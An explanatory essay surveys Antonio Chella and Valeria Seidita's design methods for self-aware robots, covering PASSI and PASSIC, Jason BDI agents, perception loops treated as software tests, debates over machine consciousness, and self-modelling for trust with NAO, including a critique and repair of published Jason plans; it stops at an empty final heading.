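# Antonio Chella and Valeria Seidita on engineering methods for self-aware robots

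## The design problem and the tools it starts from

Antonio Chella and Valeria Seidita are computer engineers at the University of Palermo who study how to design robots that represent and check their own state, abilities and actions. Chella works in robotics and in machine consciousness, a field that tries to reproduce in machines some of the functions people associate with consciousness. In *Consciousness in Humanoid Robots* (2019), a collection they edited, Chella, Cangelosi and colleagues call building a conscious robot a scientific and technological challenge. Seidita came to the subject from software engineering. According to her profile at ICAR-CNR, a computing institute of Italy's National Research Council, she began in Palermo's robotics laboratory and did her doctoral research on methods for designing multi-agent systems. An agent here is a program that perceives its surroundings,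 controls its own behaviour and acts towards goals, and one robot may run several agents.

Massimo Cossentino of ICAR-CNR co-wrote the early papers and is the author of PASSI (Process for Agent Societies Specification and Implementation), the design process the group started from. Francesco Lanza joined later, as a doctoral student working on human-robot teams.

Chella and Seidita's joint work on self-aware robots begins with two 2009 papers written with Cossentino, *Towards a Methodology for Designing Artificial Conscious Robotic Systems* and *Towards The Adoption of a Perception-Driven Perspective*. In them, the three proposed extending PASSI to robots with a perception loop, in which the robot compares what it expected to perceive with what it does perceive. Chella, Cossentino and colleagues (2010) tried the approach on a case from RoboCup, the robot football competition, with robots that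 had no prior knowledge of their surroundings. In *Self-conscious robotic system design process*, Chella, Cossentino and Seidita (2011) set out the whole extended process, PASSIC.

The group then turned to a different programming tool, the agent language Jason. The University of Palermo's publication list, *SEIDITA, Valeria*, includes a 2012 paper with Chella and Cossentino on a notation for Jason-like agents, and a 2013 paper, without Chella, on self-awareness in Jason. From 2018 the group studied robots that work with a human teammate. Lanza (2021), in *Human-Robot Teaming Interaction*, a thesis that Chella and Seidita co-supervised, lists fourteen papers they co-wrote between 2018 and 2020. Chella (2019) reported on the same line of work to the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research in *Self-Consciousness and Theory of Mind for a Robot Developing Trust Relationships*. In *Agents Showing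 Self-Disclosure*, Seidita, Sabella and Chella (2023) developed a design method from this work for robots that volunteer information about themselves. Seidita and Chella (2024), in *Explainability and self-disclosure for robot ethical introspection*, extended the work to robots that examine their own actions on ethical grounds.

The most recent joint paper on the university's list, from April 2026, is *A Methodological Framework for Runtime Ontology Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Seidita, Mosca and Chella, 2026). It deals with a robot's knowledge of the world rather than of itself. Chella also works on robots that talk to themselves, and *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion* (Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella, 2026) extends that work to emotion.

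### What designers cannot list in advance

Engineers usually settle a robot's behaviour at design time by listing the situations it will meet and writing a response to each. This works well for a welding arm behind a fence, but less well for a robot that lays a table with a person, a scenario the Palermo laboratory has used for some years. As Seidita and colleagues describe it, the designers supply the objects, the instructions, the positions and a set of plans, and rules of etiquette determine where each dish goes. Robot and person then each choose what to do next, ideally taking account of what the other is doing. Even in this small task, the right next action depends on what the person has just done. She may have already put out the forks, put them on the wrong side, or brought a serving dish that nobody described to the robot.

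Lanza separates three cases. In the first, the team works in a known place that does not change, and a standard agent program will do. In the second, the robot runs into a physical limit or an obstacle and asks the person to step in, which standard tools can also handle. The Palermo methods are for the third, hard case, in which the robot has only partial knowledge of its surroundings, its designers did not supply all the plans, and the person may also be unable to help.

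Team members also choose which actions to perform and which to hand over. Chella holds that these decisions "cannot be defined at design time", because they depend on the surroundings and on who or what is taking part. Some decisions must therefore be made at run time, while the robot is working.

A robot that has to choose between fetching the glasses and leaving them to the person needs facts about the glasses and about itself, such as whether its gripper can hold a stem, how much charge it has left, and whether it is already carrying something. Seidita and colleagues generalize this, holding that anyone choosing an action must first have a model of themselves and their capabilities, matched to the goal. Chella therefore treats the robot as part of its own environment, so that its stored picture of the world includes its internal state.

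In the short position paper *Software Design of an AGI System Based on Perception Loop*, Chella, Cossentino and Seidita want to design for a situation in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, has no prepared response to what it meets. The robot searches its memory for a ready solution, or tries to find a new one from what it has stored about itself, its capabilities and the world around it.

The argument is convincing for choices that depend on what the robot can do, but it does not cover everything a designer might fail to foresee. In the 2026 paper, Seidita and colleagues start from the same problem and propose a remedy that contains no self-model. Their software takes structured descriptions of the objects a vision system has detected, uses a large language model to propose statements about them, checks the form and consistency of those statements, and adds the ones that pass to the robot's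 store of concepts and facts. In one laboratory scenario, the system encounters an unfamiliar musical instrument and classifies it under an existing concept. In another, it encounters a kind of device nobody had modelled and adds a new concept. The validation was mostly qualitative, but the unexpected serving dish is clearly this kind of problem, because the robot lacks knowledge about dishes, which a better model of the robot would not supply.

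### The agent and its decision cycle

The group mostly builds with BDI agents. Programmers give such an agent beliefs (what it holds true), desires (states it could pursue) and intentions (what it has committed to do). The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described practical reasoning as weighing competing options based on what one wants and believes. Practical reasoning consists of deliberation, which means choosing a state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning, which means working out how to do so. Researchers still study BDI agents. Lazarin, Pantoja and Viterbo (2026), in *My Body, My Perceptions*, propose that a BDI agent embedded in hardware should perceive its own body's internal state and position as well as its surroundings.

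Jason is a language and interpreter for writing these agents. The programmer supplies some initial beliefs, some goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that calls for it), a context (the conditions that must hold) and a body (the actions). One plan for the table-laying robot might run, in plain words: when the goal is to place a glass, and a glass is within reach and the gripper is empty, pick up the glass and set it to the right of the plate. The interpreter repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs. With Lanza's account of it applied to the table, it goes like this:

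1. The agent reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. A glass has appeared on the sideboard. Each change in the beliefs counts as an event.
2. It collects messages from other agents, and a filter can discard those from untrusted senders.
3. It picks one event to deal with, by default the first in the queue.
4. It retrieves every plan whose trigger matches the event, then drops those whose context is false. If the gripper is full, the glass plan goes.
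5. From the remaining plans it takes one, by default whichever the programmer wrote first, and adds it to its intentions.
6. It picks an intention, carries out an action from it, and starts again. By default the intentions take turns.

CArtAgO, a companion framework, represents the environment. It models objects as artifacts, each with operations that an agent can perform. For example, a plate is an artifact, and placing it is an operation. In Chella's implementation on the NAO, the agent program also uses artifacts to act in the physical room.

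Jason gives the agent some flexibility, since it chooses among plans at run time. But Lanza stresses that developers write the plan library in advance and that the agent can neither revise its plans nor compose new ones. If no plan fits, and the programmer has written no recovery plan for such a failure, the goal fails. The robot with a full gripper, for example, gives up on the glass. Jason would therefore need to be modified to handle Lanza's hard case.

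### PASSI and its metamodel

A programmer who has mastered Jason still has to work out which agents the robot needs and what each should do. A design process guides this work through a prescribed sequence of activities and documents that takes engineers from requirements to working code. PASSI has five models, which engineers build through twelve activities, revisiting earlier ones as the design matures. They draw the results in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. For the table-laying robot, the five models that Chella and colleagues summarised in 2009 might look like this.

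| Model | What the engineers do | Table-laying robot |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Describe what the system must do; group these functions into agents; trace how the agents interact; specify each agent's tasks | One agent finds dishes, another chooses the next dish to place |
| Agent society | Define the concepts of the domain, the agents' communications and the roles they play | "Plate", "is on the table", "place"; the first agent reports positions to the second |
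| Agent implementation | Define the structure and behaviour of the agents, singly and together | Program classes and the flow of events among them |
| Code | Reuse stored patterns and generate code automatically | A grasping routine from an earlier robot |
| Deployment | Assign agents to processors and state any limits on moving them | Vision on a desktop computer, motor control on the robot |

Every design process assumes a metamodel, a list of the kinds of things a design may contain and how they relate. If the list includes goals and plans, engineers need an activity for modelling goals, one for modelling plans, and one for matching the two. The 2009 metamodel also separates reactive agents from rational agents. The programmer fixes a reactive agent's responses to stimuli in code, which is enough to make the robot stop when it bumps into the table. A rational agent uses a representation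 of its surroundings to decide on the best action, as the robot must do to choose the next dish.

This explains what Chella and colleagues found missing from PASSI, a process they otherwise praise as very useful for robots. An engineer could complete all twelve activities without specifying what the robot should expect to perceive or how it should compare that expectation with the outcome.

They also make a broader claim, that every new robotic system calls for a specific design method and that no standard, reusable one exists. They argue this from their own laboratory's experience rather than from a comparison of methods. In the 2023 paper, by contrast, Seidita and colleagues review several established agent methodologies and find much worth keeping: SODA's emphasis on the environment, TROPOS's analysis of goals, and GAIA's attention to organisation, which they recast as the team. They still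 want a dedicated approach for human-robot teams because, they argue, such teams work in places that are unpredictable and keep changing.

### Assembling a new process from old parts

The group builds its design processes using situational method engineering, the discipline of assembling a process for a particular situation from reusable pieces of existing ones. Each piece, called a process fragment, is a portion of a design process with its activities, guidelines and documents.

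Seidita, Cossentino and their co-workers have their own procedure for this, PRoDe (Process for the Design of Design Processes). Engineers first establish the requirements on the new process: what type of problem it must address, who will use it and with what resources, and how much experience the organisation has with similar systems. They then draw up a metamodel from these requirements, select from a repository the fragments that deal with its elements, and assemble them into one process.

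The questions about people are important. The second 2009 paper describes a laboratory where veterans of earlier projects work beside newcomers, and where designing around perception is new to everyone. These developers would rather spend their time on the robot's mission and its model of the world than on complex social structures among agents. A process for them needs explicit guidance on perception and less on the rest.

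The group had already rebuilt PASSI once. In *From PASSI to agile PASSI*, Chella, Cossentino and colleagues report that they had used PASSI with good results for four years, but fast-changing requirements led them to look for something more versatile. They reused and adapted most of its parts and cut the slow phases that produced detailed documentation, so that a designer could go quickly from requirements to code. For PASSIC, they instead added fragments from software testing.

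Much of the procedure still depends on judgement. According to the second 2009 paper, process designers choose fragments using their own skill as well as the metamodel, and the guidelines for turning requirements into elements of the metamodel were not yet finished.

### Self-adaptive, self-aware, conscious

A self-adaptive robot changes its behaviour at run time. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Ali, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes such robots as using artificial intelligence and data-driven techniques to do this autonomously when the environment changes, faults occur or objectives evolve. The common framework is a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing around a shared store of knowledge. Ali and colleagues add that engineers have no standard or formal account of what it means for a system to follow this loop, and that no modelling tool has built-in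 support for it. The Palermo group's 2009 complaint about missing methods therefore still applies.

Lanza adopts an existing scale of adaptation with four levels. Systems at the lowest level react at decision points that their designers fixed. Systems at the second level choose among several given strategies at run time, and those at the third assemble strategies at run time in a partly unknown environment. Systems at the top level rewrite their own specification, much as living things do.

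A self-aware robot represents itself, meaning that it stores and uses information about its own parts, state, abilities or actions. Usage varies, however, and in *Sensorimotor features of self-awareness in multimodal large language models*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) use "self-awareness" to mean the ability to distinguish oneself from the surrounding environment.

A conscious robot has experience. There is something it is like to be that robot.

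None of these properties implies the next. A robot vacuum cleaner that raises its suction on carpet changes its behaviour at run time, but it follows a single rule about floors and has no representation of itself. A table-laying robot with a file that records its battery charge and the objects it can grip does represent itself, but one cannot tell from the file whether the robot experiences anything.

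Chella and Seidita's papers do not always distinguish the terms. The second 2009 paper describes machine consciousness as the capability of "having experience or being aware" of what happens in the environment, although a robot could have one without the other. Both 2009 papers also describe the robot as simulating conscious behaviour, which is a more cautious claim. Their metamodel defines the "conscious agent" as a software component that implements the robot's awareness of itself, and the definition does not mention experience.

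In the position paper, Chella and colleagues go further and argue that addressing subjective experience is essential to building an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. They adopt externalism, the view that experience is a single process uniting activity in the brain with the perceived event outside it. They write that the physical correlate of a robot's experience would then lie in the causal processes between robot and environment, not in the images the robot generates internally. A reader who accepts externalism might regard a robot with a perception loop as a candidate for experience, but PASSI, Jason and the other tools work the same way and produce the same robot whether or not the reader accepts that view.

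## Designing a robot that checks its own expectations

### The perception loop

Chella had built a perception loop before the group set out to design one methodically. It ran on CiceRobot, a wheeled robot that guided visitors around the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento in Sicily. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* (Chella and Macaluso, 2007) describes a controller that sent each motor command both to the robot and to a simulator, which held a three-dimensional model of the museum with the robot in it. After the real robot moved, its camera took a picture. The simulated robot made the same move, and the simulator drew the picture the camera should have taken from the new position. A comparator measured how far the long vertical edges in one picture were from the matching edges in the other, and the simulator used the difference to correct its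 estimate of the robot's position.

The simulator began with many possible positions. It drew the expected picture for each, kept the positions whose pictures best matched the camera's, moved those positions according to the next command, and repeated this until they converged on one moving point. Engineers call this method a particle filter. The simulator then passed the corrected position to the controller, which could adjust its plan.

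The robot could also plan with the simulator. It predicted the outcome of each available command and chose one using a criterion such as how close the outcome was to the goal. It then repeated these steps from the predicted position until it had a complete plan.

Chella and Macaluso compared CiceRobot with a version that steered by odometry alone, estimating its position from its wheel movements. The two robots followed nearly the same path at first, drifted apart early in the tour, came close again when they turned into a corridor, and then separated again. The researchers concluded that the loop made the robot more precise. This is plausible because odometry errors accumulate, but their graph plots only the distance between the two paths, so it does not show which robot stayed closer to the intended route. The odometry version also did not use the camera to correct itself, so any gain may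 come simply from using a camera rather than from the loop.

In the second 2009 paper, Chella and colleagues describe a more general loop with two kinds of expectation. A table-laying robot that sees the rim of a plate expects the rest of the plate in the same scene. When the robot grips a glass, it expects a later scene in which the glass has risen. Designers store some expectations in advance, and the robot learns others by associating situations it has encountered together. An attention mechanism selects which parts of the scene to compare, because many matches are useless. One robot may run several loops, such as one that tracks objects with the camera and another that looks for free space.

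### Treating the loop as a software test

Before running a program, software testers write down the result it should produce, called the oracle. They then run the program and log how the actual result compares with the oracle. In both 2009 papers, Chella and colleagues apply this scheme to a robot's plans. The plan's simulated result serves as the oracle, what the robot senses is the actual result, and the log records the difference.

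When a program fails a test, a programmer rewrites it, but the robot has to correct itself while it is running, either by adjusting a parameter such as its speed or by dropping its plan and making another.

In the second 2009 paper, the robot drafts a plan and runs it in simulation. If the simulation succeeds, the robot starts carrying out the plan in the real world, even though plans that work in theory often fail in practice. Chella and colleagues consider this reasonable because the robot has no better plan, and only execution can show whether this one is right. At intermediate points, the robot compares the real situation with the simulated one. If they match, it becomes more confident in the plan. Otherwise, a correction is needed. If the plan succeeds in the real world, the robot stores it and will choose it again in the same situation, with the loop still supervising.

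In an invented example, a NAO robot has to walk two metres straight ahead to a table, and its designers have set a tolerance of 10 cm. The simulator predicts that halfway through the walk NAO will be 1.00 m forward and 0.00 m to the left, but the sensors measure 0.96 m forward and 0.12 m to the left. The error is the straight-line distance between the two points, √(0.04² + 0.12²), or about 13 cm. This exceeds the tolerance, so NAO logs a mismatch, slows down, and simulates the rest of the walk from its current position. If the next check also fails, it abandons the plan and looks for another route.

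The 2009 metamodel gives designers terms for describing such a robot. Each robot has reactive and rational agents and exactly one conscious agent, which runs the perception loops. A stimulus may be an outside event or a change in the position of the robot's own wheels. The robot pursues goals through plans, which consist of actions. A test checks a plan. It contains a log and a set of simulated acts, which are the plan's actions with their estimated results.

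To help engineers design these elements, the group borrowed two activities from the Unified Process, a widely used design process for object-oriented software, and added them to PASSI's agent society model. Planning Test covers the expectation, and Executing Test covers the comparison. Each activity has two tasks.

| Activity and task | Who does it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning Test: test plan | Analyst | Requirements document, description of the environment, model of the robot's architecture | A plan naming the component to test and the goal it serves |
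| Planning Test: test design | Designer and analyst | Test plan, architecture | A specification of the expected behaviour, and a test case |
| Executing Test: test execution | Designer | Test case | Test result, as structured text |
| Executing Test: test evaluation | Designer | Test result | Test report describing the log, as free text |

The test case gives the name and location of each module under test, its inputs and its oracle. In the Unified Process, the test case also contains the log, but the group moved the log to the test report because a robot can only fill it in after comparing the simulation with reality.

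In the table, a human designer executes the test, but in the finished system the robot makes the comparison. Chella and colleagues explain in the first 2009 paper that the second activity is meant to design the part of the robot that will produce the log. The documents are therefore best read as specifications for checks that the robot will later run. Neither paper explains how a programmer turns a free-text report into a working comparison.

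### From analysis to code

The two 2009 papers cover only the first iteration of the new process, which the group had not yet tested as a whole. Chella and colleagues took the process through to implementation in their 2011 chapter on PASSIC. Hernández, Sanz and colleagues (2011), writing in the same volume, *From Brains to Systems*, describe the chapter as focusing on what is specific to self-conscious robots across the whole engineering life cycle. The 2010 journal article *From Modeling to Implementing the Perception Loop in Self-Conscious Systems* deals mainly with configuration, the part of the process that enables the robot to decide and to learn from experience.

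For the walking NAO, the analyst might start by listing "reach the table" among the requirements and assigning walking to one agent and vision to another. While modelling the agent society, the analyst would choose the walk as a test scenario and look for modules whose loops would give useful feedback on it, such as the one that estimates position. The designer would then specify the inputs and the expected positions. During implementation, programmers would write a conscious agent that starts the simulator, reads the sensors, compares the simulated results with the sensor readings and chooses a correction. Finally, the engineers would decide which computer runs which agent. A 3D simulator may well need a desktop computer, in which case the checks would depend on that computer's connection to the robot.

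### The trials with NAO and in RoboCup

In a March 2010 paper, Chella and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which they paired a real NAO robot with a virtual one in Webots, a commercial 3D simulator. NAO had a set of primitive behaviours, and in Webots the researchers could edit its movements and surroundings. Engineers commonly use simulators to find out how a robot will behave under particular working conditions. Chella's group used Webots to generate the expected results of a mission from the designed behaviours, so that they could compare the real robot's results with them.

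The two NAOs worked separately, and the system compared the simulation's results with the real robot's parameters only when it identified a stop condition. This check was more limited than the one the same paper proposes, which would match a prediction of the whole perceptual state, for instance a rendered image, with the incoming data. Chella and colleagues contrast their loop with classic feedback, which controls a robot through a few quantities such as position and speed.

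They give no performance figures, such as a success rate or size of error, and no comparison with a NAO lacking the loop. Their stated aim was to verify that the loop and the design method were usable. The trial suggests that the parts can run together, but it provides no evidence that they improved NAO's performance.

In *An Approach for the Design of Self-conscious Agent for Robotics* (2010), Chella, Cossentino and colleagues used the RoboCup case to describe the design activities and to illustrate how a robot could decide what to do in an unknown situation and learn from the experience. They cite work on case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. This technique would suit a robot that searches its memory for a ready answer, as the group intended NAO to do.

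The testing analogy is harder to apply to a robot without prior knowledge, like those in the RoboCup case, because a simulator needs a model of the surroundings before it can predict anything. Chella and colleagues rely on the robot to learn this model from experience, so its expectations will be least reliable when it first arrives, which is also when it most needs them.

Papers in the field often gave little detail about their results. In their introduction to *From Brains to Systems*, Hernández and colleagues complain that authors and editors are unwilling to publish robots' failures, which turn up in funny YouTube videos instead.

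### How the check can fail

Suppose the designers of the walking NAO modelled a hard floor, but the room has a carpet. The real robot slips, the simulated one does not, and the log records mismatches. The mismatches alone do not show whether the plan, the motors, the sensors or the simulator is at fault. The corrections in the second 2009 paper are to tune the plan's parameters or replace the plan, but a replacement that the robot tries in the same simulator will inherit the same mistake about the floor. CiceRobot used the mismatch to correct the simulator's estimate of the robot's position. In the 2009 account of the loop, the vision system also learns a new expectation after a surprise, but the two testing activities include no step for repairing the simulator.

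The problem is worse when the expectation and the observation share an error. If NAO estimates its position by counting its own steps, its feet can slip while the count still agrees with the simulation. The log then shows a match, and the robot may store a bad plan as a success.

The tolerance is another weak point, because neither 2009 paper gives a rule for deciding how large a difference counts as a mismatch. If the tolerance were 2 cm, NAO would stop to correct ordinary wobbles in its walk and might never reach the table. At 50 cm, it would pass every check and could still end up beside the table instead of in front of it.

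Designers must also choose what to monitor. Chella and colleagues suggest a perception loop for each component of the architecture, or at least for the most strategic ones. If the designers monitor NAO's position but not its grip, the robot can drop the glass on the way and still record a success when it arrives within a centimetre of the right spot. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant for situations that designers cannot list in advance, yet they must still decide in advance where to look for surprises.

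A check can come too late. In the first 2009 paper, the robot compares expectation with reality once the plan has ended, and in the NAO trial it did so at the stop condition. The invented NAO might keep drifting after the halfway point and finish 1.90 m forward and 0.40 m to the left, an error of about 41 cm. A check at the end would detect this, but by then the robot could only walk back, which would be of little use if it had carried a full glass past the table's edge. The intermediate checks in the second 2009 paper are clearly better for such tasks, though they require more computation. The group later returned to prediction with an anticipation module for human-robot teams.

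### The claim of self-consciousness

In *A Robot Architecture Based on Higher Order Perception Loop*, Chella bases a robot's self-consciousness on higher-order perceptions, which are the robot's perceptions of its own inner world, while first-order perceptions are of the outer world. In the first 2009 paper, Chella and colleagues cite the argument that a real robot may have many perception loops in action and that this realises its self-consciousness.

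When NAO checks its distance from the table, it perceives the outer world. A higher-order loop might track how accurate its camera-based predictions usually are, detect that they have been getting worse all morning, and switch to another sensor. That would be useful, and it would make the robot self-aware in the engineering sense. In the published part of the metamodel, a test evaluates a plan, and no element represents a check on another check.

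Comparing expected with measured values is not enough for experience. A car's engine controller compares the expected oxygen level in the exhaust with the measured level and adjusts the fuel, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Chella and colleagues therefore need a further argument, and in the 2010 NAO paper they take it from externalism, which places experience in the process that connects robot and world. A loop that matches a whole predicted scene with incoming data connects the robot to the world more tightly than feedback on a few quantities does.

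Three years earlier, Chella and Macaluso had instead written that the picture CiceRobot's simulator drew "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot". Chella and colleagues reject that view in the 2010 paper. Both robots worked in much the same way, predicting a result and comparing it with what happened, so the change of view must have come from philosophy rather than from anything the robots did.

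In their externalist argument, Chella and colleagues also do not explain how tightly a robot must be coupled with its surroundings to have experience, or why a coupled robot should have experience at all. In their trial, the real and virtual NAO ran separately until the stop condition, so comparing them did not couple the robot more tightly with the room while it was moving, which is when an externalist would expect it to be perceiving.

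### The intermediate level fallacy

Chella himself later co-wrote a general criticism of designs for conscious machines, *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* (Manzotti and Chella, 2018), which argues that most approaches take the same two steps. Researchers first pick something they know how to describe or build, such as a global workspace, a central store that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. They then redefine consciousness as little more than that, for example by equating it with access to centralised information, but nobody explains why such access could not take place without experience.

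Manzotti and Chella trace the habit to the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that even a complete account of the physical facts would leave experience unexplained. They argue that anyone who accepts this claim puts consciousness beyond the reach of engineering and settles for a substitute. They find this habit in theories based on functional organisation, information, the body, action and cognition.

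Manzotti and Chella do not discuss PASSIC, but their criticism applies to what the group claimed for it. Comparing expected with observed behaviour is familiar and buildable, and the watering down occurs in the 2009 papers, where Chella and colleagues write that detecting differences "represents the robot conscious reasoning". The approach most resembles a theory that Manzotti and Chella single out, the philosopher Alva Noë's view that perceiving is implicitly understanding how one's movements affect sensory stimulation. A simulator that draws the picture a camera should take after a movement is a mechanical version of that understanding. Manzotti and Chella object that it is unclear why such knowledge should lead to conscious experience, and the same objection applies to the simulator.

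Externalism only partly protects PASSIC from the criticism of intermediate levels. It places experience in the causal process between robot and world rather than in the comparison, but Manzotti and Chella also count interactions between body and world as intermediate levels. They make the more radical proposal that the experience is the external object. When an agent deals with a banana, nothing inside the agent is yellow, elongated and slightly bent, but the banana is, so they identify the experience with the banana itself. The agent's body matters because it allows the object to affect what the agent does.

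If they are right, NAO's experience of a glass would be the glass, and the simulator, the test and the log would at most help the glass have its effect. A simpler robot that reached for the glass without predicting anything might equally count as conscious. The proposal therefore gives no particular reason to choose PASSIC over PASSI when designing a conscious robot.

The proposal has difficulty with dreams and hallucinations, where the object seems to be missing. Manzotti and Chella answer that these experiences consist of objects the agent met earlier, which still have effects through its nervous system, and they admit that this needs much more discussion. They explain differences between observers by treating an object's properties as relative to the perceiver's body, much as a vehicle's speed is relative to whoever measures it. A critic can also put their own question to them and ask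 why a banana's effect on a body should amount to an experience of the banana. They reply that the yellow of the experience is the yellow of the banana, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who adds a second, subjective yellow. Defenders of the hard problem reject this, so the reply is unlikely to persuade them.

Manzotti and Chella also concede that designers with the wrong theory of consciousness may still build a conscious robot, because what they build depends on the physical world and not only on their concepts. Their criticism therefore undermines the group's reason for calling a PASSIC robot conscious, but it does not show that the robot is not conscious.

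## Building a model of the robot's own actions and abilities

A robot with a perception loop can measure how far it ended up from where it expected to be, but the person waiting for it can't tell from that distance whether to charge the battery or move a chair. In 2019 Chella, Seidita and Lanza worked on this problem with Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study trust at Italy's Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies. In *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, the group links each of the robot's actions to the beliefs that the action depends on. When an action goes wrong, the robot can check those beliefs and give a reason, which the group calls a justification. They hypothesise that this ability is one of the main ingredients of trust between a person and a robot.

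### A relation with five terms

Castelfranchi and Falcone use "trust" for three things: an attitude that lets one predict and evaluate another's behaviour, a decision to rely on the other's abilities, and the act of entrusting. They write the relation as TRUST(X Y C τ g), where g is X's goal. If a person wants NAO to move a box, X is the person, Y is NAO, and g is to have the box moved.

| Term | Meaning | Box example |
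|---|---|---|
| X | The trustor, who has a goal | The person |
| Y | The trustee, who acts | NAO |
| C | The context in which Y acts | The room |
| τ | A causal process, made up of an act α and its result p | Carrying the box, and the box's new position |
| g | X's goal, which p must include | The box in the right place |

The relation lists the five terms needed to describe a case of trust. Castelfranchi and colleagues also cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust as a subjective probability that someone will perform an action on which one's welfare depends, but they give no rule for calculating this probability from the five terms.

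In the original theory, the trustee's beliefs are only implicit. The 2019 paper makes them explicit by splitting up τ. The act α becomes a set of small plans π₁ to πₙ, the result p becomes the set of their results, and the goal now coincides with p. Each small plan joins one action to the beliefs it needs:

πᵢ = γᵢ ∘ Bᵢ, and therefore α = ⋃ (γᵢ ∘ Bᵢ)

Here γᵢ is an action, Bᵢ is the part of the robot's belief base that the action needs, and ⋃ collects the pairs for all n actions. The small circle only pairs an action with its beliefs. It doesn't mean applying one function after another, as it usually does in mathematics.

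The group gives the example of a person leaving an office. To open the door, she has to know that it needs a key and have the key with her. If she fails to get out, she can go through the beliefs attached to each step and find that the key is missing.

The formula does not fully specify a program. A union has no order, so the formula does not show that she must reach the door before opening it, and the programmer has to specify that order in the plan. Each Bᵢ also comes from the initial belief base, so the formula does not account for conditions the robot discovers later, such as a second lock.

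### From goals to the assignment tree

In the report to the US Air Force, Chella describes four design steps that produce these pairs. For the box-carrying robot, they go roughly like this:

1. The designer breaks the main goal into subgoals, some of them alternatives and some all necessary. Here the robot must find the box, grasp it and reach the position.
2. The designer describes the environment, including the robot, in terms of concepts (a box), predicates (its size, or whether NAO has dropped it) and actions (holding it).
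3. The designer works out plans and actions for each subgoal, and assigns the subgoal to the robot if it has the necessary abilities. NAO can grasp a small box and tell boxes of different sizes apart.
4. The designer draws an assignment tree, which links each action to the abilities and knowledge it requires.

The upper part of the tree is a TROPOS-style diagram of goals, plans and actions. Such diagrams do not normally show beliefs, so the group adds them at the bottom as dotted circles. Lanza explains that this breakdown makes it possible to identify which action caused a failure.

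Castelfranchi and colleagues write that the robot creates and maintains a model of itself. In these four steps, however, the designer creates the model, and the robot keeps the beliefs in it up to date.

The group also adds two functions to the BDI decision cycle. The function action(Bαᵢ, Cap) chooses what to do next from the beliefs tied to an action and the robot's abilities for it (Cap). If, hypothetically, a box were 30 cm wide and NAO could hold at most 20 cm, this function should rule out lifting it. After the robot has evaluated an action, justify(αᵢ, Bαᵢ) derives the justification from the same beliefs. The published algorithm calls this function for every action, whether or not the action failed. Neither the workshop paper nor Chella's report defines how either function works.

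### The reasons NAO gives

In the trial, NAO had to carry a box across a room. The group published five Jason plans for the last subgoal, reaching the position. The first splits it into going ahead and holding the box. Two plans make NAO walk if its battery level is at or above a limit, and otherwise say that its battery is exhausted and ask to charge. The other two make NAO hold the box if it has not dropped it, and otherwise say "The box is dropped."

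The programmer typed both sentences into the plans in advance. NAO selects a plan by comparing two battery figures, as any Jason agent would, and then speaks the sentence in that plan. The published excerpt never calls justify, and the belief sets B₁ and B₂ appear in it only as labels. A Jason programmer could have written the same five plans without knowing about trust theory. Castelfranchi and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that their model does not change how one implements the agent and only adds a way of matching knowledge to actions.

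The sentences are still useful, as a printer's "out of paper" message is. But a general justify function, which the NAO plans lack, would do more. After a failure, it would search the beliefs attached to the action, find the condition that did not hold, and fill in a template such as "I did not walk because my battery is at 15% and I need 20%." The designer could write one template instead of a separate speaking plan for every fault. Chella describes something similar elsewhere in the report, where the robot infers the reason for a failure from the precondition that did not hold and sends it to its teammates.

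Even a general function could report only what the robot believes. If a faulty sensor read 15% when the battery was nearly full, NAO would give a clear but false explanation.

### What a working version needs

The five plans would not work as printed. In Jason, an exclamation mark before a name in a plan's body marks a subgoal, and the interpreter looks for a plan to achieve it. The first plan lists going ahead and holding the box without exclamation marks, so Jason would treat both as actions and never use the four plans that check the battery and the box. The subgoal those four plans serve also has a name that begins with a capital letter, which in Jason indicates a variable. These may be mistakes only in the printed version, since the paper includes pictures of NAO carrying out the task and giving a justification. However, Lanza's thesis reprints the plans with the same faults.

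Adding the exclamation marks exposes another problem. In Jason, a plan succeeds once every step in its body is complete, and speaking counts as a step. With its battery at 15%, NAO would ask for a charge, treat "go ahead" as achieved, and move on to holding the box without having walked.

The timing is also wrong. Castelfranchi and colleagues want NAO to walk and hold the box at the same time, but the semicolon between the two steps makes Jason run them in sequence, so NAO would check for a dropped box only after the walk. Jason also checks a plan's conditions only when it selects the plan. With the exclamation marks in place and an invented limit of 20%, the battery plans would give these results:

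| Battery level that NAO believes it has | Result |
|---|---|
| 60% | NAO walks |
| 15% | NAO asks to charge, then carries on as though it had walked |
| 22% at the start, 18% halfway | NAO keeps walking and says nothing |
| No reading | No plan applies, and the goal fails without a reason |

The last case is awkward for a method meant to explain failures. The two plans for holding the box have a similar gap, because both require a belief about the robot's vision parameters. Without that belief, NAO could not even report that it had dropped the box.

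A repaired version might look like this, leaving out the plan that closes NAO's arms around the box:

```
+!reached_position <- !hold_box; !go_ahead; ?at_target.

+!go_ahead : battery_limit(L) & battery_level(B) & B >= L
   <- walk_to_target.

+!go_ahead : battery_limit(L) & battery_level(B) & B < L
   <- say("My battery is too low to walk."); .fail.

+dropped(true)
   <- stop_walking; say("I dropped the box.");
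      .fail_goal(reached_position).
```

The instruction `.fail` prevents Jason from treating an apology as a success. The last plan runs as soon as the robot believes it has dropped the box, even in the middle of the walk. The query `?at_target` tests the result pᵢ by checking whether NAO has arrived. The group's formula includes this result, but the published plans never check it. The programmer would still have to write plans for what NAO does after a failure, such as waiting for a charge and trying again, and a plan for a missing battery reading.

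### What the trial tested

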